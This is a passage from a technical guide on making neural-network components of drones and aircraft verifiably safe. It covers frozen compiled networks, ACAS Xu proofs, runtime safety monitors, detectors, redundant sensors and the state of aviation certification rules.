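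Measuring the program repeatedly does not give such a bound, because a pass that takes 5 milliseconds on average may take 12 when another program uses the same memory. If analysis can guarantee only that a pass finishes within 20 milliseconds, two passes fit into a decision period instead of ten. That rules out smoothing, and would also rule out the interval bounds if they needed three passes.

Execution time is easier to analyse for neural networks than for most programs. An ordinary feed-forward network carries out the same multiplications and additions for every image, and a processor can compute a ReLU without branching, so the number of operations is known in advance. Execution time still varies, mainly because of caches, shared memory and, on some processors, slower handling of extremely small floating-point numbers. Methods that run the network a variable number of times don't have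 a fixed operation count. With double masking, for example, an attacker's patch can trigger the second round, so the engineer has to plan for the longest case.

A predictable code generator uses this regularity to translate the trained network into plain C code in which every loop has a fixed length and every array has a fixed place in memory. The code uses no library that chooses between algorithms at run time. A timing tool can then count the operations in each loop and add the processor's worst-case delays. The code also fixes the order of additions in every sum, provided the C compiler is not allowed to change it, so the verifier can analyse exactly the sums that the device computes.

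Generated code of this kind also helps with traceability. Vidot and colleagues explain that aviation software standards expect each line of embedded code to trace to a requirement. An engineer can trace a loop to the layer it implements and show that the code computes that layer, but cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, because the weights come from training. Plain, predictable code is usually slower than a vendor's optimised library, so it may require a smaller network or a faster chip.

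### A procedure for the finished device

The order of the work matters, because compiling the network after the proof can invalidate it.

1. **Freeze the compiled network.** The engineer stores the program, weights, scale factors and preprocessing code together, computes a checksum over all of them, and records the compiler version and its settings.
2. **Fix the order of operations.** She specifies the number format, the number of cores and the rounding rule, and turns off any feature that selects a faster algorithm at run time. Running the same images repeatedly on several devices should give identical scores down to the last bit.
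3. **Verify that version.** The best evidence is a proof about the exact arithmetic on the device. If no verifier supports it, she needs a proven bound E on the difference in scores and a verified margin above 2E. It is also worth running attacks on the device itself, since a single success inside the attack set shows that the proof, or its link to the device, is wrong.
4. **Bound the execution time.** The analysis has to use the finished program on the target processor, with the drone's other programs running.
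5. **Repeat after any change.** Retraining, a new compiler, a library update or a replacement chip can each alter the arithmetic or the timing. If only the timing changes and the scores remain provably identical, the robustness proof still applies. Otherwise the verifier has to run again, and the 208 hours that Kaulen and colleagues needed for one method, even with a short time limit, suggest how expensive a minor update could become.

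## Keeping the system safe when the network is fooled

A robustness certificate covers the network's output, but the safety of people near a drone depends on what the drone does. An engineer can therefore try to prove that the whole device stays safe. If the network has only a few inputs, she can check it over every input it can receive. If it has too many for that, she can add a safety monitor, a simple component that takes over when the device comes close to a safety limit, and prove that the device stays safe whatever the network outputs. Both proofs work without a list of attacks, but they assume that the device's measurements are accurate.

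### Checking a small network everywhere

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which is too large for older flight computers. Researchers then trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and the networks together take up less than 3 megabytes.

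Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation (nine values) determine which of the 45 networks runs. The network scores five advisories, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak turn of 1.5° per second to either side, and a strong turn of 3° per second to either side.

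In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked ten properties, each of which covers a whole region of inputs rather than a ball around one recorded encounter.

| Property | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: with a distant, much slower intruder, the score of "clear of conflict" stays below a limit | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2: in similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
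| 3 and 4: with the intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 84 | 84 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: consistent advice in particular regions | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7: no strong turn while vertical separation is large | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8: after "weak left" and with large vertical separation, only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The counterexample to property 8 exposed a real error, since the network's output for that input differed from the table's. The 35 refutations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder is far away. A refutation can therefore mean that the property is wrong.

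The settled checks took about ten days of computing in total. Most of the ACAS Xu times in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) are between one and 30 seconds, and newer verifiers have also settled the five checks that had timed out.

Verifying a network one input region at a time can leave gaps. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes a method that groups known inputs into regions and tries to prove that the network's advice stays the same throughout each one. It produced proofs for 177 regions of an ACAS Xu network, but 52 of those proofs ruled out only particular wrong answers.

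### Proofs that include the aircraft's motion

Each of the ten properties concerns a single decision. A network that always commands a turn when an intruder is ahead could still command a left turn one second and a right turn the next, so that the aircraft flies straight into the intruder. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reported that there was still no proof that collisions were impossible.

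Such a proof requires closed-loop verification, which analyses the network together with the motion of the aircraft. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes two common strategies. One follows the loop for a limited number of steps. The other divides all possible situations into a finite number of cells and analyses the loop over unlimited time.

In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source stand-ins for the real system because parts of it were not public. One advises turns and the other advises climbing or descending. They divided the possible states of the aircraft into cells. For each cell, a verifier finds all the advice the network could give anywhere inside it. A model of the aircraft's motion then gives every cell the aircraft could reach one second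 later. The calculation repeats until it reaches a near collision or the set of reachable cells stops changing. If the set stops changing without containing a near collision, no near collision can happen within the model.

For turns, with both speeds fixed, this took 14.8 billion queries to the verifier and 227 processor-hours. The aircraft always stayed at least 1,046 feet apart, about twice the 500 feet that define a near collision. The proof for climbing and descending took 5.5 hours, and it still held when the aircraft's acceleration differed from the expected value by up to 5 feet per second squared. The proof failed if the pilot could respond three seconds late, because the network might keep reversing its advice before the pilot acted on it. Forbidding a second reversal restored the proof.

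In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) examined the 45 original networks over their full range of speeds. They worked backwards from every possible near collision, one second at a time, to see whether it could have begun with the intruder still out of range. To keep the number of cases finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the network. The method works for any architecture because it only runs the network at grid points.

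The search usually found near collisions in less than a minute, and they also occurred when the original networks ran without rounding. Bak and Tran found them even though they assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight. In one case, the aircraft was already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turned it back. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right just before the collision, as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180° to 180°. In a third, a slow aircraft began to turn as soon as the intruder came into range but could not get away in time. Bak and Tran suggest giving alerts at a greater distance, so the third collision may be due more to the system's range than to the network.

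Random testing rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran found an average of 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters when the aircraft stayed at the same height, but only 0.07, or about one per 21 million encounters, when the height difference was shrinking.

They did prove safety for aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, and the proof took 32 minutes. But it covers only the version that rounds its inputs, so a manufacturer relying on it would have to build the rounding into the product.

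Larger systems are still difficult. According to Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, the best closed-loop verifiers cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear motion of practical autonomous systems. They describe each step by

x_{t+1} = x_t + (F(x_t) + B·u(x_t) + ε)·δ,

where x_t is the state, such as position and speed, F is the system's own motion, u is the network's command, B describes how the command acts, ε is a disturbance and δ is the length of the step. Their verifier chains one copy of the network per step and encloses F between linear bounds, much as linear relaxation encloses a ReLU. If the result is too loose, it splits either a neuron or the range of a state variable. This keeps track of how the values in one step depend on earlier ones and, by their account, improves significantly on earlier tools. It also means that looking one second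 ahead at the example drone's rate would take 20 copies of its network.

### Why a camera has too many inputs

If each of ACAS Xu's five inputs could take 100 values, there would be ten billion combinations. A computer checking a million per second would finish in under three hours.

In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center check a network against the lookup table it is meant to reproduce. They run the network on every point of the table's grid and store the table's answer wherever the two disagree. The device looks in this small store first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The best networks reproduce at least 97% of the table, and for a simplified horizontal system, the network and store together take up almost a thousand times less space than the table. The combination gives the table's answer at every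 grid point, including any mistakes in the table. Between grid points, this guarantee applies only if the device rounds its measurements to a grid point.

The example drone's camera can produce about 10^362,508 different images. A verifier can check them by region instead of one by one, but it must be given the right answer for each region. "The intruder is directly ahead" can be written as a few ranges of numbers. Nobody has a comparable formula for the images that show a person, which is also why the engineer could not write down her ideal attack set.

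A generative model can reduce the number of inputs a verifier has to cover. In one benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, a network steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The benchmark joins this network to a model that generates the images from four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers for changes in the surroundings. The verifier then only has to cover those four. The proof would still not cover a patterned sheet on the taxiway.

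### False measurements

Even a proof that covers every possible input does not help if an attacker can feed the network false data. Suppose a transmitter on the ground reports an aircraft that isn't there. The network receives five ordinary numbers and gives the right advice for that imaginary encounter, but following that advice may turn the drone towards a real aircraft.

In 2024, Giacomo Longo and colleagues demonstrated an attack of this kind in the laboratory, using radio signals to make TCAS, the collision-avoidance system now used on airliners, respond to aircraft that did not exist. TCAS does not use a neural network, and replacing its logic with a verified neural network would not have prevented the attack.

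Small measurement errors are easier to include in a proof, but they can make it fail. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the measured position to be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, a limit a spoofer could exceed, they could no longer prove the horizontal system safe. In many cells, both a strong left and a strong right turn became possible, so the model could alternate between them until a near collision.

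### The Simplex design

An engineer can leave a camera-based network unverified and instead limit what it can do. Lui Sha described this approach in 2001 as the Simplex architecture, and engineers now often use the broader term "runtime assurance". The device has a capable but unverified controller, a simple backup controller, and a switch that selects between them. The switch and the backup form the safety monitor.

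A state is recoverable if the backup can take over there and keep the device safe indefinitely. Before passing on a command from the network, the switch checks whether every state the command could lead to is recoverable. If any is not, the switch gives control to the backup, which also keeps the device in recoverable states. A device that starts in a recoverable state is therefore still in one after every step.

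This argument does not depend on how the network chose its command, so it holds for every possible image. That would be logically impossible for a useful classifier's robustness certificate. It is possible for the monitor because the monitor guarantees only that the drone won't crash. A fooled network can still give the wrong label, delay the parcel or choose a bad route.

Control engineers often describe the recoverable states with a barrier function, which is zero or positive in safe states and which the controller must never let go negative. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, point out that finding a valid barrier for a large nonlinear network is still an open problem. A monitor avoids much of this difficulty because its barrier only has to work for the simple backup controller.

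### Braking on an independent sensor

Suppose the example drone is flying towards its landing spot at 10 metres per second. A van is parked there, but a patterned sheet on its roof makes the network label the spot as clear. The drone takes 0.2 seconds to begin braking and then slows down by 4 metres per second every second. It needs

v·t + v²/(2a) = 10 × 0.2 + 10²/(2 × 4) = 2 + 12.5 = 14.5 metres

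to stop. A separate range sensor, such as a radar, measures the distance to whatever lies ahead, and the monitor brakes before that distance falls below 14.5 metres. The barrier function is the measured distance minus the stopping distance. Since the monitor never uses the camera image, no attack on the camera can prevent it from braking.

| Speed | Delay | Braking | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
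| 5 m/s | 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 4.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 14.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 17.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 0.2 s | 2 m/s² | 27.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 0.2 s | 4 m/s² | 54.0 m |

The delay must include the time since the last range measurement, the monitor's calculation time and the motors' response time. The engineer must also allow for the worst command the network could give during that delay. If the drone accelerates at 4 metres per second squared for the whole 0.2 seconds, it reaches 10.8 metres per second and needs 16.7 metres to stop. The monitor can either use this larger distance or enforce its own speed limit. If the sensor can be wrong by half a metre, the engineer must add that to the distance.

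### What the braking proof assumes

The range sensor has to detect the obstacle and report its distance correctly. Some sensors miss thin wires or glass, and an attacker may be able to interfere with the sensor directly.

The calculation is valid only if the drone can brake at the assumed rate. A multirotor drone brakes by tilting and using its motors, so a tailwind, a heavy parcel or a weak battery can increase the stopping distance. Halving the braking rate almost doubles that distance, so the engineer should use the lowest rate she can justify, not the average from test flights.

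The drone's stopping distance is enough only if the obstacle does not approach. Stopping takes 2.7 seconds, during which a cyclist coming the other way at 5 metres per second covers 13.5 metres, so the drone would need 28 metres to stop before they collide. Even then, the cyclist may ride into the stationary drone. Julian and Kochenderfer met the same problem with aircraft. Their method cannot guarantee safety against an intruder that is at least as fast and agile as the aircraft avoiding it, because the intruder can chase the aircraft.

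Finally, the drone needs a safe place to stop. It can hover only until its battery runs out, and an aeroplane cannot stop in the air at all. An insulin pump can prevent an overdose by stopping delivery, but going without insulin becomes dangerous after some hours.

The example drone must eventually land, so the monitor has to treat the ground as an obstacle too. At a descent of 1 metre per second, the drone can stop within 0.33 metres, so the monitor can let it come close. But a distance reading alone does not distinguish grass from a person lying on it. The engineer could add a sensor that measures the shape of the ground and block landings on any surface that isn't flat. This would rule out some usable landing spots and still miss a person hidden under a flat cover. The monitor can guarantee that the drone does not fly into an obstacle at speed, but the drone still relies partly on the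 network to identify a safe landing spot.

The monitor must also be independent in practice. It should run on a separate processor so that a crash of the network's program cannot block it. If the monitor needs its own neural network to interpret the range data, the engineer has to certify that network.

### The cost of false stops

The range sensor takes 20 measurements per second, or 72,000 an hour. If one in 10,000 shows an obstacle that isn't there, the drone makes about seven false stops an hour.

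The monitor could wait for two such measurements in a row. If the errors were independent, this would reduce false stops to about one every 1,400 hours and add only half a metre to the stopping distance. But raindrops and insects often affect several measurements in a row, so the real improvement would be smaller.

Some unnecessary stops come from the proof rather than the sensor, because the proof requires the monitor to assume the worst case. The monitor therefore brakes for a branch that the drone would have passed safely. More accurate models of the drone's motion and a narrower field of view reduce these stops, but each gives the engineer more to verify. Flying more slowly also reduces them because the drone needs less clear space ahead.

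Designers of crewed aircraft have faced the same trade-off. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16s have carried a system that takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The pilot corresponds to the unverified controller. The designers considered it more important that the system itself cause no harm and not interfere with the pilot than that it prevent crashes, because pilots would switch off a system that interfered too often.

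An attacker can also cause stops, for example by throwing leaves in front of the drone. The monitor still keeps people safe, but the parcel doesn't arrive.

### Detectors for unusual images

The engineer could also use an out-of-distribution detector to try to recognise images that the network is not fit to judge. The detector measures how much a new image differs from the training images, often by comparing the network's internal values with those it produced in training. If the difference is large, the backup takes over. This can catch accidental problems such as a dirty lens or an unfamiliar landscape.

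Detectors have done much worse against attackers who know about them. Carlini and Wagner, for example, attacked ten detectors by searching for images that fooled both the classifier and the detector. Such a search can follow the gradient of the detector's score as well as the classifier's.

Florian Tramèr's 2022 paper *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* gives a more general reason. Suppose a classifier with a detector accepts every clean image and labels it correctly, and for any image within a distance ε of a clean one, it either gives the right label or raises an alarm. One can turn it into a classifier that never raises an alarm and is robust up to ε/2. Given a clean image altered by at most ε/2, the new classifier searches within ε/2 of the altered image for one that the detector accepts, and returns the label the original classifier gives it. The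 search always succeeds because the clean image is within that distance. The image it finds is at most ε from the clean one, so its label is correct.

A detector that caught every attack of up to 8/255 would imply a classifier that is robust up to 4/255. That classifier would rely on a search that takes far too long to run, so detection could still be easier in practice. But Tramèr found that the results claimed for most of the detectors he examined would imply classifiers far more robust than any known, which is more likely to be due to weak tests than to a breakthrough.

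Some detectors come with proofs. In 2020, Julian Bitterwolf and colleagues used interval bounds to guarantee that a network's confidence stays low throughout a small ℓ∞ ball around an unfamiliar image. That guarantee has the same limits as any other norm-ball certificate. A detector also can't flag a recording of an empty field, because the recording looks like the training images.

A detector's false alarms add to the false stops. A detector that flags 1% of ordinary frames would raise 720 false alarms an hour on the drone. An alarm is still a useful extra reason to switch to the backup, but a safety proof should not depend on detectors.

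### Redundant sensors

If a camera and a lidar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a million. But an attacker can make the failures coincide. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed objects whose shape hid them from the camera and lidar networks of self-driving systems at the same time, with a success rate above 90%.

In that attack, the lidar still received reflections from the object, but the network that interpreted them failed to recognise an obstacle. A monitor that brakes for any solid reflection ahead might well have stopped the car, but it would also cause more false stops. An attack that Cao and colleagues published in 2023 would be a problem for the monitor too, because it uses laser pulses to make real obstacles disappear from a lidar's data.

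Feeding all the sensor data into one network does not guarantee protection against a compromised sensor, because its false data may outweigh true data from the others. A fixed rule, such as taking the middle of three range readings, is easier to analyse. If at most one sensor is compromised, the middle reading always lies between the readings of two uncompromised sensors. For example, if those two report 14.2 and 14.4 metres, a false reading of 60 gives a middle value of 14.4, and a false reading of 0 gives 14.2.

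Using the smallest of the three readings instead protects the drone as long as at least one sensor is uncompromised, but an attacker who controls a single sensor can stop the drone at any time. The middle reading limits both kinds of attack, but fails if two sensors are compromised. Three identical lidars would be a poor choice for either rule, because one laser attack might work on all of them. A radar, a lidar and an ultrasonic sensor have less in common, although they also differ in range and accuracy.

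### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues propose extending this kind of proof to much more capable AI systems. In their approach, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may bound the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out.

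The braking monitor is a very small example. Its world model contains a stationary obstacle, a delay of 0.2 seconds and a fixed braking rate. The specification requires the distance to stay above zero, and the stopping formula supplies the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues want world models that cover far more, and hope AI systems can help write them for people to check. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed Safeguarded AI, a related programme under Dalrymple, with £59 million.

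The main objection is that the proof applies to a model of the world, not the world itself. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that nobody has models of the human body or of society detailed enough to prove that an AI system's actions won't cause harm, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to use such models. Defining harm is a separate problem, because "the advice does not injure anyone" is harder to specify formally than "the distance stays above zero".

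Supporters can reply that a world model need not be exact, as long as it includes every outcome that could occur. The drone's engineer does this when she assumes the worst braking rate instead of predicting the wind. This works well for a few physical quantities. For something as complicated as a human society, a model broad enough to be safe would probably allow so many outcomes that the verifier could prove nothing useful.

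Recent progress has been easiest to see in verifiers applied to small systems. One benchmark in the 2025 competition requires a proof that a simulated quadrotor is stable, using a network with 275 parameters and six inputs. The benchmark's world model is a small neural network trained to imitate the aircraft's motion, and the proof does not cover the difference between that network and a real quadrotor. The 2026 method of Akinwande and colleagues handles nonlinear motion directly, but closing the gap to practical autonomous systems is still a goal. AI tools can help people write verifiers faster, as Vibecheck's two-month development showed. They could also draft world models, but someone would still have to compare those models with the real world, which a verifier cannot do.

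## Presenting the evidence to a certification authority

By this stage, the engineer may have a robustness proof, a frozen program and a braking monitor. To put the example drone into service, she also has to convince an authority that the evidence for the whole product is good enough. Most of that evidence is about things a robustness certificate does not cover.

### What an authority asks for

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists questions to ask applicants seeking approval for an AI-based system. Applicants should be able to explain what the system is for, where it may operate and which uses are prohibited. They also need evidence for normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, a description of how they chose and labelled the data, and a plan for detecting attacks, misuse and declining performance in service. The amount of evidence should be proportionate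 to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

| What the authority wants to know | What a robustness certificate supplies |
|---|---|
| What the component is for and where it may operate | Nothing; the engineer must settle this before choosing an attack set |
| Whether the data represent the operating domain | Nothing |
| How well the component performs on new inputs | Certified accuracy on a test set, as a statistic |
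| Whether small disturbances change the output | A proof for each certified input |
| How it behaves in abnormal conditions | A proof for the conditions that the engineer can write as formulas |
| Whether the device behaves like the verified network | Evidence only if the proof has practical soundness |
| What people must do when it fails | Nothing |
| How someone will notice problems in service | A log of uncertified frames, if the device computes certificates in flight |

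A certificate helps with only a few of a certification authority's questions, but tests are weak on those few. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) lists six characteristics that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects applicants to turn into requirements. One is sensitivity, which is how much the output changes when the input changes. A test measures sensitivity at chosen inputs, while a Lipschitz constant bounds it for all inputs.

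The authority may also ask why it should trust the verifier. Aviation has a separate standard, DO-330, for qualifying tools whose mistakes could hide an error in the product. A verifier that replaces tests is such a tool, and verifiers in the 2025 competition did produce false proofs. EASA's paper suggests that AI-based tools need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The same reasoning could apply to a verifier that produced checkable proofs.

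### Why testing alone cannot support the strictest limits

On large aeroplanes, a failure that would probably destroy the aircraft must occur less than once in 10⁹ flight hours on average. Regulators derived this limit from accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with system failures causing about a tenth of them. They then assumed that each aircraft has around 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing 10⁻⁶ by 10 and then by 100 gives 10⁻⁹.

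If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To support a limit of λ with 95% confidence, the trial must be long enough that a system at the limit would have at most a 5% chance of getting through it:

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20)/λ, or about 3/λ.

For a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour, that is 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 342,000 years.

| Effect of the failure | Limit per hour | Software level | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 aircraft always flying |
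|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | A | 3 × 10⁹ | 342 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | B | 3 × 10⁷ | 3.4 years |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | C | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| Minor | 10⁻³ | D | 3,000 | 3 hours |

One failure during the trial would raise the test time required for the catastrophic category to about 4.7 × 10⁹ hours, and a change to the software would normally restart the count. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that quantifying the reliability of life-critical software this way is infeasible because it takes far too long.

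The same arithmetic applies to test images. If the drone's network labels 10,000 independent images correctly, the engineer can be 95% confident that it errs on fewer than 3 in 10,000. At 72,000 frames an hour, that still allows almost 22 errors an hour. Successive frames look alike, so the errors would probably come in runs, which is worse for a landing than isolated errors.

### Why DO-178C fits learned components badly

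Aviation authorities examine how developers built and checked their software, because testing it for 342,000 years is impossible. The main standard is DO-178C (2011), which the European standards body EUROCAE publishes as ED-12C. It sets more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous, from 26 at level D to 71 at level A.

Developers break down what the system must do into requirements detailed enough to write code from. They must then be able to trace each requirement to code and tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Tracing backwards exposes code that no requirement calls for.

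Suppose the requirement is "report a person whenever one is on the landing spot". In a conventional program, the developers would define intermediate steps, such as finding an outline and measuring its size. A network has no such steps between the requirement and its weights. An engineer could trace every weight to the requirement, but she could do the same for a network with a hidden fault, so the trace would not show whether the network meets the requirement.

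Coverage measurements also lose their value for neural networks. At level C, tests must execute every statement in the program, and at levels B and A they must also exercise its decisions in increasing detail. In ordinary code, an unexecuted branch often means that a test is missing or that the program contains code that shouldn't be there. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. One picture of an empty lawn would run every loop in the drone's generated C code, so the engineer could reach full coverage without testing an image of a person.

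*What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, describes how engineers check that software stays safe with invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. For an altitude reading, they can test values just outside the permitted range. Images have no such simple range, because any array of 224 × 224 colour pixels is a correctly formatted image, including one of a patterned sheet.

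How much these problems matter depends on the use. In a 2021 case study of a network that reads runway signs, Holzapfel and co-authors considered versions of the system ranging from level D to level B.

### What learning assurance adds

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned work of showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements, generalises to new data and is sufficiently robust. Requirements for the data and the finished network partly replace the missing requirements that would link the system to the network's weights.

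Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design down one side and the matching tests up the other. Learning assurance adds a second V, making a W. The team derives data requirements from the operating domain, collects separate training and test sets, trains the network and verifies it. It then converts the network into the program for the device and verifies that too. For the drone, the data requirements might specify heights, seasons, kinds of ground, and people lying down or partly hidden.

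According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's objectives include measurable limits on how much performance may drop on new data and evidence that conversion has not degraded the network. Changing the processor requires a new analysis of which evidence still holds.

The FAA is concerned that the planned industry standard for learning assurance concentrates more on the development process than on the finished network. This concern is reasonable, because a network trained on well-managed data can still have a dangerous blind spot. A robustness certificate has the opposite limitation. It applies to the finished network but does not show whether the training data included, for example, people lying down, so an authority has good reason to want both kinds of evidence.

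### What ForMuLA and MLEAP found

EASA has studied formal methods (mathematical proof techniques) in two projects. In one, ForMuLA, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. They used formal and statistical methods to check the network's data, its stability and robustness, and whether it behaved as intended, and reported in April 2023. For an estimator like this, a useful property might be that a small error in a vibration reading never changes the predicted life by more than a stated number of hours.

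The project concluded that formal methods can provide evidence for several of EASA's objectives, but that the tools need to handle larger networks and more inputs. The application was favourable because maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, where they have far more time to check a strange estimate than the drone has to check an image.

A consortium of Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis carried out MLEAP, a broader two-year study for EASA. It covered speech recognition for air traffic control, aircraft damage detection, and ACAS Xu. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report in *MLEAP* that today's tools can mostly prove local properties, which hold around particular inputs. Proofs over all inputs are possible only in special cases with few dimensions, such as the collision-avoidance networks described earlier.

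The study rates formal methods as suitable for showing that a trained network is stable and for working out which states a system can reach. It recommends combining them with statistical tests to explore unusual cases. It rates them as unsuitable for checking the training algorithm, which is probably too large, and as poorly suited to measuring bias. The study's account of these limits is more credible because Numalis sells a formal verification tool and so had little commercial reason to understate what such tools can do.

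Differences in terminology could cause trouble in an application. EASA uses "stability" for behaviour on regular inputs and "robustness" for behaviour on adverse ones, while ISO/IEC standards tend to call both robustness. EASA may therefore treat a proof against ordinary camera noise as evidence of stability, even if the proof's title contains the word "robustness".

Galibert and colleagues also tested generalisation bounds, formulas that limit how much worse a network may perform on new data than on the data already seen. The bounds were precise for moderately sized networks but inconclusive for deep ones. For certified accuracy, the engineer can use a simpler calculation. With n independent test images that training did not use, Hoeffding's inequality shows with 95% confidence that the true certified accuracy is at most

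√(ln(20)/(2n))

below the measured one. For 10,000 images, this is 1.2 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. The difficulty is collecting images that really are a random sample of the operating domain. Galibert and colleagues found almost no tools designed to measure whether a dataset is complete and representative.

### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposal for binding AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal will connect these general specifications to existing aviation regulations, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation.

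Until the rules are final, applicants work from EASA's concept paper. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people or work under their oversight. EASA states that it is not definitive guidance, although the agency can refer to it in individual projects. In June, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03, which adds reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where the human user may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. The example drone chooses its landing spot without a person in control, so the guidance that covers it is still a proposal.

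The standard that is meant to fill in the technical detail, ED-324/ARP6983, is also late. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International are writing it together. Their presentation to the FAA, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the target. In autumn 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Its supporting documents, including worked use cases, should follow by mid-2027. A separate report on information security for AI-based systems was also a draft, with the same target date as the standard.

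Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first edition, if published, would cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for the most critical levels, A and B. EASA also intends at first to exclude learned components at levels A and B, and to accept only networks trained on labelled examples before deployment.

The FAA instead works from individual applications. When existing rules do not fit, the applicant and the FAA agree on acceptable evidence and record it in an "issue paper". The FAA wants to begin with frozen networks in less critical functions and write broader guidance from that experience. An early applicant can therefore proceed before a standard is published, but may have to negotiate much of what the standard would have settled.

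### The first applications

The clearest example of that route is a small network from Collins that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. It replaces a conventional algorithm that needed more computation. Collins chose a level D function because the pilot can ignore a bad recommendation. The company gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, details of the data and training, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper setting out how such evidence could show compliance.

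*Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) reports that Collins worked with the FAA for over a year, and quotes its engineer Kyle Ford as saying the aim was to test the certification path. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, call the project proof that existing processes can certify machine learning. That claim goes a little further than their evidence, because agreeing on how to show compliance is not the same as approving a finished product. The evidence they list also doesn't include a robustness proof.

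PilotEye, a camera system that detects other aircraft, is a more demanding application. AIN (2025) reported that its Swiss developer, Daedalean, was seeking level C certification from the FAA and EASA for PilotEye and a helicopter version. In late 2025, AOPA, the US pilots' association, wrote that no authority had yet certified safety-critical AI for civil aviation. Bezzecchi and colleagues had expected EASA's first formal approvals by the end of that year, but no public announcement seems to have followed.

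### Cars, medical devices and the AI Act

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on older standards for faults and for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its design is inadequate. The manufacturer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and a robustness certificate can be part of that argument. In Europe an authority approves each vehicle type before sale, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.

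A separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers deliberate attacks. Under it, engineers list possible attacks and rate each one's potential harm and feasibility. One way to rate feasibility is by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attacker would need. Engineers would probably rate a sticker attack on a road sign as easy once someone has published the pattern. A proof of robustness to small changes in every pixel would not alter that rating, because the sticker is outside the set of attacks the proof covers.

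Authorities have accepted learned components most readily in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, mostly for radiology, where a doctor usually examines the same images. The evidence is usually the device's performance on patient data, and reviewers can weigh the risks against the benefit to the patient. The agency can also approve a plan for updates in advance, so that the manufacturer can retrain the network within stated limits.

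Article 15 of the AI Act applies across industries and requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It mentions inputs designed to make a model err, but specifies no norm, radius or proof method. A draft European standard, *prEN 18282* (2026), contains cybersecurity specifications for AI systems and may eventually give manufacturers more definite guidance.

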